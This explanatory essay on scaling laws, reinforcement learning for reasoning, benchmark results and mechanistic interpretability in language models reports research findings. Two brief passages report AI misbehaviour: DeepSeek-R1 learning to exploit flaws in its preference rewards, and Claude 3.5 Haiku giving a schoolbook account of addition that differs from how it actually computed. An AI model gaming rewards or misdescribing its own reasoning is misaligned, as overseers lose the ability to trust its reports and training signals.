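With a fixed amount of computation, a laboratory can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the model. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Several laboratories then trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each.

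Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It did better than Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

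Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb. By that rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's computation to train a model with about 51 billion weights on about a trillion tokens of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate. Programmers usually lower it gradually during training so that the model makes smaller adjustments towards the end. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model and measured performance along the way. A model halfway through a long schedule is still making large adjustments, so it scores worse than one that has finished a short schedule on the same amount of text. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and led the team to the wrong balance between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small.

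Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of weights, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, challenged the DeepMind team's reported confidence intervals. The rule of thumb also covers only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run.

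The Chinchilla correction changed a few numbers in the training recipe and added no new mechanism, which fits the scaling hypothesis well. But finding those numbers took hundreds of training runs, and well-funded laboratories had followed the wrong advice for two years.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 is 117 times the size of GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it for longer, on more text from more varied sources. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture, its method of setting initial weights and its way of splitting text into tokens. They made one change to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens. In alternate layers, GPT-3 attends only to nearby tokens, which saves computation.

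The team put more work into the data. They started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept the 570 gigabytes that most resembled high-quality writing. They removed near-duplicates and added books, English Wikipedia and WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three points from other users. WebText2 supplied under 4 per cent of the available tokens but 22 per cent of what GPT-3 saw in training, so the model's abilities depend partly on which pages Reddit users chose to share, as well as on its size.

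GPT-3's most surprising ability was learning a task from its prompt. A user could type a few solved examples followed by a new case, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly, although its weights didn't change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: predict the last word of a passage | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
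| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag: choose the best ending | 85.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions: answer factual questions | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

Developers had trained most of the earlier systems specifically for each test. GPT-3 had no such training, so even its lower scores were evidence of generality. It still did worse than people on HellaSwag, where they score 95.6 per cent. A bug in OpenAI's filter had also left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues thought the bug made little difference to most results.

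Doubling the size of the best language model had recently added only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark, and some researchers concluded that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record by 18 points. Part of the gain came from including examples in the prompt. Unlike an ordinary prompt, the examples made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. When Brown and colleagues gave examples to a smaller model from the same series, with 2.7 billion weights, it also beat the previous record holder, which had 17 billion.

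### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over all the text, so it is a poor measure of any one ability. Gwern gives the example "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to the loss for the whole sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning to predict the pronoun perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.014 bits per character. Better spelling could lower it by as much.

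Gwern thought the last small reductions in a language model's loss would be the most valuable. A model that learns how often each letter occurs cuts its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5, but it still produces gibberish. Later gains require grammar, then facts, and eventually keeping track of who is alive in a story. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model could match it only by understanding what people understand. He admitted the argument had always felt to him "like a magic trick". A model might use all its capacity to memorize facts, or need more text than exists, and never reach human performance.

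The way researchers score a test can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent and then to 60 per cent. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared once the scoring gave partial credit.

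Even a smoother measure doesn't make the abilities predictable from the loss. Forecasting a model's arithmetic would require knowing how p for arithmetic depends on the average loss over all text, and the scaling laws don't include that. The examples in the LAMBADA prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent and raised GPT-3's by 10. Nobody could have predicted from the loss curve at what scale the examples would start to help.

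### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Next-word training rewards a model for matching what people wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding correct answers instead. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how its researchers took a language model that had finished next-word training, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. Answer. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning first and a final result in a marked place.
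2. Score. A program checks the result against the known answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. It rewards correctness and the required layout, and ignores the quality of the reasoning.
3. Compare. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust. Gradient descent makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move at once.

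Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, ignoring the reward for layout. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

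Training took 10,400 rounds of 32 questions and produced about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9, and to 86.7 when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Both final scores are above the average for human competitors. The model's answers grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common. The researchers hadn't given it worked examples of such behaviour before the reinforcement learning began.

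This is some of the best published evidence against claim (a), that the learning procedure must be complicated. The reward is a few lines of code and contains no advice on how to solve a problem. But the model already got some answers right, and it had learned from text in which people reason and correct themselves, so the reward may have strengthened habits it already had. The researchers also intervened once, doubling the maximum answer length after 8,200 rounds, and accuracy jumped at that point.

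DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with more training stages. The researchers first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They added a reward for staying in one language, although this slightly reduced performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the next set of selected examples numbered about 800,000. For general conversation, a separate network trained on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3 predicted which answers would be preferred. The researchers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 rounds, because with more training the model learned to exploit flaws in them.

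Most of these stages made the model's answers more readable or polite, or made the model more versatile. The large gain in mathematics had already come from the simpler procedure. Anyone who assumes that a modern chatbot needs every stage of its training to be intelligent will therefore overestimate how complicated the procedure has to be.

### Benchmark results in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported that the best score was about 5 per cent when the set came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. The corrections may account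 for some of the rise, but hardly for most of it.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning, because the player has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game.

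In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

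The higher score is a fair measure of the whole system, because the adapter adds memory but contains no solutions to the games, and a person playing a game can also remember her reasoning between moves. It is a weaker measure of the model alone. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests that memory wasn't enough on its own, since it describes a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which still scored far below Astra.

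Laboratories have released stronger models since then. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65. In *AI #197*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, so models that do better on tests aren't always more useful.

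### What developers have added to next-word training

High scores in 2026 are evidence about simple learning procedures only if simple procedures produced them, and developers have added a good deal to the next-word training used for GPT-3.

| Addition | How it works | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Curated data | Developers remove duplicates and poor text and choose the mix of sources | Judgements about which text is worth learning from |
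| Human feedback | People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the model trains to please that network | Preferences |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | A program rewards correct answers and working code | Problems with known answers or tests |
| Tools | The model runs code, searches the web or uses other programs | The tools |
| Surrounding software | A harness stores notes, condenses long histories and decides what the model sees | Memory and control over the model's input |

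The additions affect the three measures of simplicity differently. Curated data and human feedback mostly add knowledge, while the program that adjusts the weights stays about as short as before. DeepSeek's reward adds a short program and a large collection of problems. Tools and harnesses can be long programs, but they needn't change the weights, so they make the finished system more complicated without changing how it learned.

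Outsiders can't check how far this holds for the strongest models. OpenAI says Astra combines years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). Like other closed laboratories, OpenAI doesn't publish its full procedure or the computation it used. Mowshowitz reports that it has begun to publish the perplexity of its base models over time, which lets outsiders follow how well those models predict text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss in nats, about 5.7 for GPT-3 by the formula above. Outsiders still can't tell how much of an improvement came from scale, better data or new algorithms.

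The models with the best-documented training are not the most capable ones. Fairly simple published procedures gave GPT-3 a wide range of abilities and DeepSeek-R1-Zero strong performance in mathematics. Astra does far more, but its code might contain thousands of special mechanisms. Even if it does, simpler code might be enough to produce the same abilities.

### Objections to scaling as a route to general intelligence

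Most respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey doubted that scaling up existing approaches would be enough, and the new scores haven't ended the debate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. One of his arguments is that errors build up. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1 per cent chance.

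DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence against the assumption that a model can't recover from its mistakes. As its answers grew longer they also became more accurate, partly because it went back and corrected earlier steps. LeCun's other main argument, that text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and acting in the physical world, is harder to answer, because no mathematics score can refute it. But he wants to replace next-word training with networks that learn to predict the world from video and other sensory data. Like Sutton, who would rather have systems learn from their own experience, he is looking for a better general procedure, so his objection gives little support to claim (a).

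Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns in their examples, whereas people learn rules that cover every case. In one of his demonstrations, a small network learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, which means they ended in 0. Given 1111, it output 1110, because its training had never required a 1 in the last place.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, make a similar case with more mathematics. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average loss on data like its training data, but deduction, they argue, requires a model to be right on every valid input. There are a million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 999. A model that gets all but ten right is 99.999 per cent accurate, but it hasn't learned addition. György and colleagues prove that, even for some very simple rules, a large class of learners,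 including transformers trained by gradient descent, will pick up a shortcut that works only on familiar data. Avoiding this requires either a learner and data closely suited to the task or an enormous number of examples.

They also cite many failures, including a study in which GPT-4 solved 0.6 per cent of a set of travel-planning problems. They concede that newer models often fix the reported failures, but doubt that the fixes address the underlying problem, since people keep finding new failures of the same kind.

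This is a strong objection to trusting a language model where every answer has to be right. It is a weaker objection to calling one generally intelligent, because people also make mistakes in long sums, and use paper or a calculator to avoid them. A model that can write and run a correct addition program will get all million sums right. ARC Prize also observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand. Marcus, who disputed in September 2026 that Astra was a general intelligence, could be right that reasoning needs symbols and still be wrong that people have to build them in. György and colleagues propose a different goal for learning as the remedy, and a procedure with that goal might also be short.

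A third objection is that language models need far more data than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words, which is about a thousand times as much. By the same estimate, Chinchilla trained on about 4,500 times as many words as the person takes in. Critics infer that people must learn by a better method.

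Part of the reply is Zador's point that evolution has already prepared human brains. People also learn from sight, touch and action. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss, and GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples after training. None of this closes the thousandfold gap between the amount of text models and people learn from. The gap shows that next-word training uses data wastefully, which could be a serious obstacle in subjects with little data. But a procedure that wastes data can still have a short program.

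Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the most interesting form of the scaling hypothesis can't be tested. They use "weak" and "strong" differently from Gwern. Their weak version says that loss falls as a power law of computation, which an experiment could easily refute. Their strong version says that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. This version can't be tested because, if an ability fails to appear, a believer can always say the model was too small. They add that nobody has good tests of an AI system's cognitive abilities, so even a success is hard to interpret.

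They are right that the strong version, as they state it, can't be tested. When Gwern asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do, he answered, "I don't know." But a believer can make the hypothesis testable by naming the test and the scale in advance. Gwern came close when he estimated from the GPT-3 graphs that models would solve many benchmarks, such as WinoGrande, a test of common sense about pronouns, by the time they had 10 trillion weights. To check such a forecast, researchers need to know a model's size and how it was trained, and closed laboratories don't publish enough detail.

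## What training builds inside a network

The number of weights in a trained model sets only an upper limit on how complicated the model is. GPT-3's 175 billion weights are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for claim (b), that whatever does the thinking must contain a great deal of machinery. A short program can print a million digits of pi, and a network's weights might likewise carry out a method that takes only a few lines to write down. To find out, researchers have to work out what the weights do, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability.

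Researchers usually start by recording activations, the numbers that the parts of a network output as they process an input. A pattern in the activations suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove that the network uses it, so researchers then interfere with the network. In an ablation, they switch off a part and see what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace a part's activations with those from a different input. For example, while a network is working out 226 − 68, a researcher might give one layer the activations it had for 21 + 17. If the answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that layer matters for arithmetic.

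### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where the count returns to 0 after 112. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do it. The network had about 227,000 weights, going by the dimensions they give. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

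The network first memorized the training sums and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quickly became almost perfect on sums it had never seen. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn addition into rotation, a method nobody had programmed. It is easier to follow on an ordinary 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5:

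1. Turn each number into an angle and take its cosine and sine. For 9 the angle is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. For 5 it is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
   - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
3. Score every possible answer C with a third identity, cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. For 2 o'clock, at 60°, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, the highest possible. For 3 o'clock it is 0.87, and for 8 o'clock it is −1.

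With 113 hours, one trip round the circle hardly separates neighbouring answers, because the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. So the network used five circles at once. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

Ablations confirmed that the network relied on this method. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from its output except the five frequencies, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions worse. Removing any one of the five made the loss much higher.

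The researchers also worked out why the network stopped relying on memory. Their training program shrank the weights slightly at every step, a common technique called weight decay. The circle method needed smaller weights than the memorized answers did, so weight decay favoured it. The circle method formed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, while performance on new sums hardly changed, and the memorized answers then faded. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the networks never switched to the circle method.

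This trained model is far simpler than its 227,000 weights suggest, since five frequencies and three identities describe almost everything it does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in another network, which does modular addition with images. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explains that the circle also suits multiplication modulo 113, because the 112 non-zero numbers form a cycle under multiplication.

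But networks don't always learn this method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites work showing that networks without attention can solve the task without these identities. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the method elegant but specific to modular addition. The task is also unusually well suited to a compact solution, because one short rule generates all 12,769 answers, which isn't true of most of what people write.

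### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models with about 6 billion to 70 billion weights complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, they found many neurons that each followed a rough rule, rather than a single method that covered every problem. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

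Rough rules can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts those from 140 to 165, and a third boosts those that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

The researchers classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons by the rule each seemed to follow, then switched off the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that a rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. Many answers were still correct, partly because several rules support each one. In another model, Pythia, the rules built up gradually during training, and they saw no sign of a different method that came first or took over later.

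This supports claim (b) for these models, because a list of thousands of rough rules is much longer than the schoolbook method. But people chose the categories, and they could have missed a simpler pattern that cuts across them. Llama 3 also reads any number up to 1,000 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as children do. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read single digits might work differently.

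The contrast with the small network is also less sharp than it looks. Zhou and others found wave-like features in language models doing addition, though Nikankin and colleagues, who cite this work, think these features are only part of the mechanism. The two descriptions overlap, since a rule about the last digit repeats every ten numbers, like a wave with a period of ten.

### Parallel paths and planned rhymes

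In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, performs a wider range of tasks. A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so they trained a stand-in network that reproduces the model's activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6. They drew a graph of which features influenced which, then tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

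For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, because it had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote and had learned to add in a different way.

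The last-digit feature also became active outside of sums, when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Using one mechanism for both sums and citations is simpler than having a separate rule for each, so the network is intricate but not just a collection of special cases.

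Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a word the researchers had picked made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. These results are relevant to the dispute over whether models "just" predict the next word, because the model chose earlier words to suit a later one. It may not always plan, since the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

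"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its most consistent finding was "massive complexity" inside the model, even in simple contexts. The paper compares this to biology, where evolution follows basic principles and produces intricate organisms. Some of the complexity may come from the researchers' tools, which can make one mechanism look like several by splitting it into multiple features. Braitenberg's warning about overestimating complexity could therefore apply even to researchers who can see some of a network's internal workings.

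### A shared workspace

If a large model has a compact core, it might be in whatever the model's different tasks share. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a candidate in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they measured how a small change in the model's internal state affects its chance of saying that word, now or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This let them identify which words were active inside the model, even if it never said them.

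When the network was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

About 25 words were typically active at once, and they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues argue that many parts of the network read from and write to this small set, which they call a workspace. In one test, they swapped the internal word for Spanish with the one for French while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when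 it continued the passage.

Suppressing the workspace hardly affected the model's performance on multiple-choice questions or its judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Under the strongest suppression, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text. According to Anthropic, the workspace is not involved in most of what the model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

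In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the work, call the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a detailed version of the theory that they can test. They note that the workspace appeared even though neither the network's design nor its training explicitly required one. But they point out that the model's workspace holds 25 concepts, far more than the three or four that people can usually hold in mind, though some of the 25 may be different words for the same idea. They also expect a workspace in the brain to use specialized cells and activity that circulates and sustains itself, while the model's workspace is spread over ordinary units and largely lacks such activity.

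The method finds only concepts that a single token can name. One test of whether the workspace serves many purposes gave uneven results. A swap such as China for France should change the model's answers about capital, language and continent, but across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Anthropic built the model and ran the study, so outside checks are valuable. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model.

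The workspace shows that reasoning in a large model can pass through a narrow channel. That reasoning may still be complicated, because most of the machinery that selects and uses the channel's contents lies outside it.

### How much of the size is needed

Researchers can also test claim (b) by making a model smaller and seeing what it loses. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of Llama 3's middle and later layers were enough for one kind of arithmetic. This is weak evidence about the whole model, because the other neurons do other work. Even addition and multiplication relied on partly different neurons.

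Pruning removes weights from a network without targeting a particular task. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed up to 60 per cent of the weights, over 100 billion, from each of two language models about the size of GPT-3. Without retraining, the models predicted text almost as well as before. But each still had about 70 billion weights, far more than a compact core would have.

Some of a language model's weights seem to store facts. In 2023 Tian Jin and colleagues found that removing more than 30 per cent of a model's weights clearly damaged its recall of facts from training. With 60 to 70 per cent removed, models could still largely use information in the prompt to find answers in a long text or learn a pattern from examples. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge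 per weight. At that rate GPT-3 could store about 350 billion bits, and no short program could reproduce that many unrelated facts.

Smaller models have also caught up with older large ones. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in 2024, has 3.8 billion weights and scored 69 per cent on MMLU, slightly above Chinchilla with 70 billion. Its developers trained it on heavily filtered web pages and on text that other models had written. They reported that it did poorly on trivia because it had too little room for facts, and suggested giving it a search engine. So part of what a large model contains could be stored outside it, though the model would still need the ability to use it.

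Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that facts and skill are not neatly separate in a model. When they suppressed the workspace, their model could still pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it did much worse when it had to produce the answer to a trivia question itself. Recalling a fact on demand seems to need some of the same machinery as reasoning.

In distillation, a small model learns from a large model's answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on answers from its 671-billion-weight model R1, and the small model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When the researchers instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, as they had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it scored only 47 per cent. A network of that size could hold the skill, but trial and error was less effective at producing it. Part of a large model's size may therefore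 be needed only for a simple procedure to learn, and not for the finished model to work.

### Whether there is a compact core

Nanda's network and Claude differ roughly as we would expect if a trained model gets most of its complexity from its data. A network that learns modular sums well can be simple because those sums have a very short description. A large body of human writing has no such description, so a model that learns from it can be intricate even if its training program is short.

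The evidence is weaker on whether the complexity is necessary. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small part of the mechanism. Their stand-in network also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't use it to explain how the model selects which earlier words to use. The unexplained part could be thousands more special rules, or a general method that researchers can't recognize with present tools. The weights of Nanda's network would have seemed just as disorderly before anyone looked at the right frequencies.
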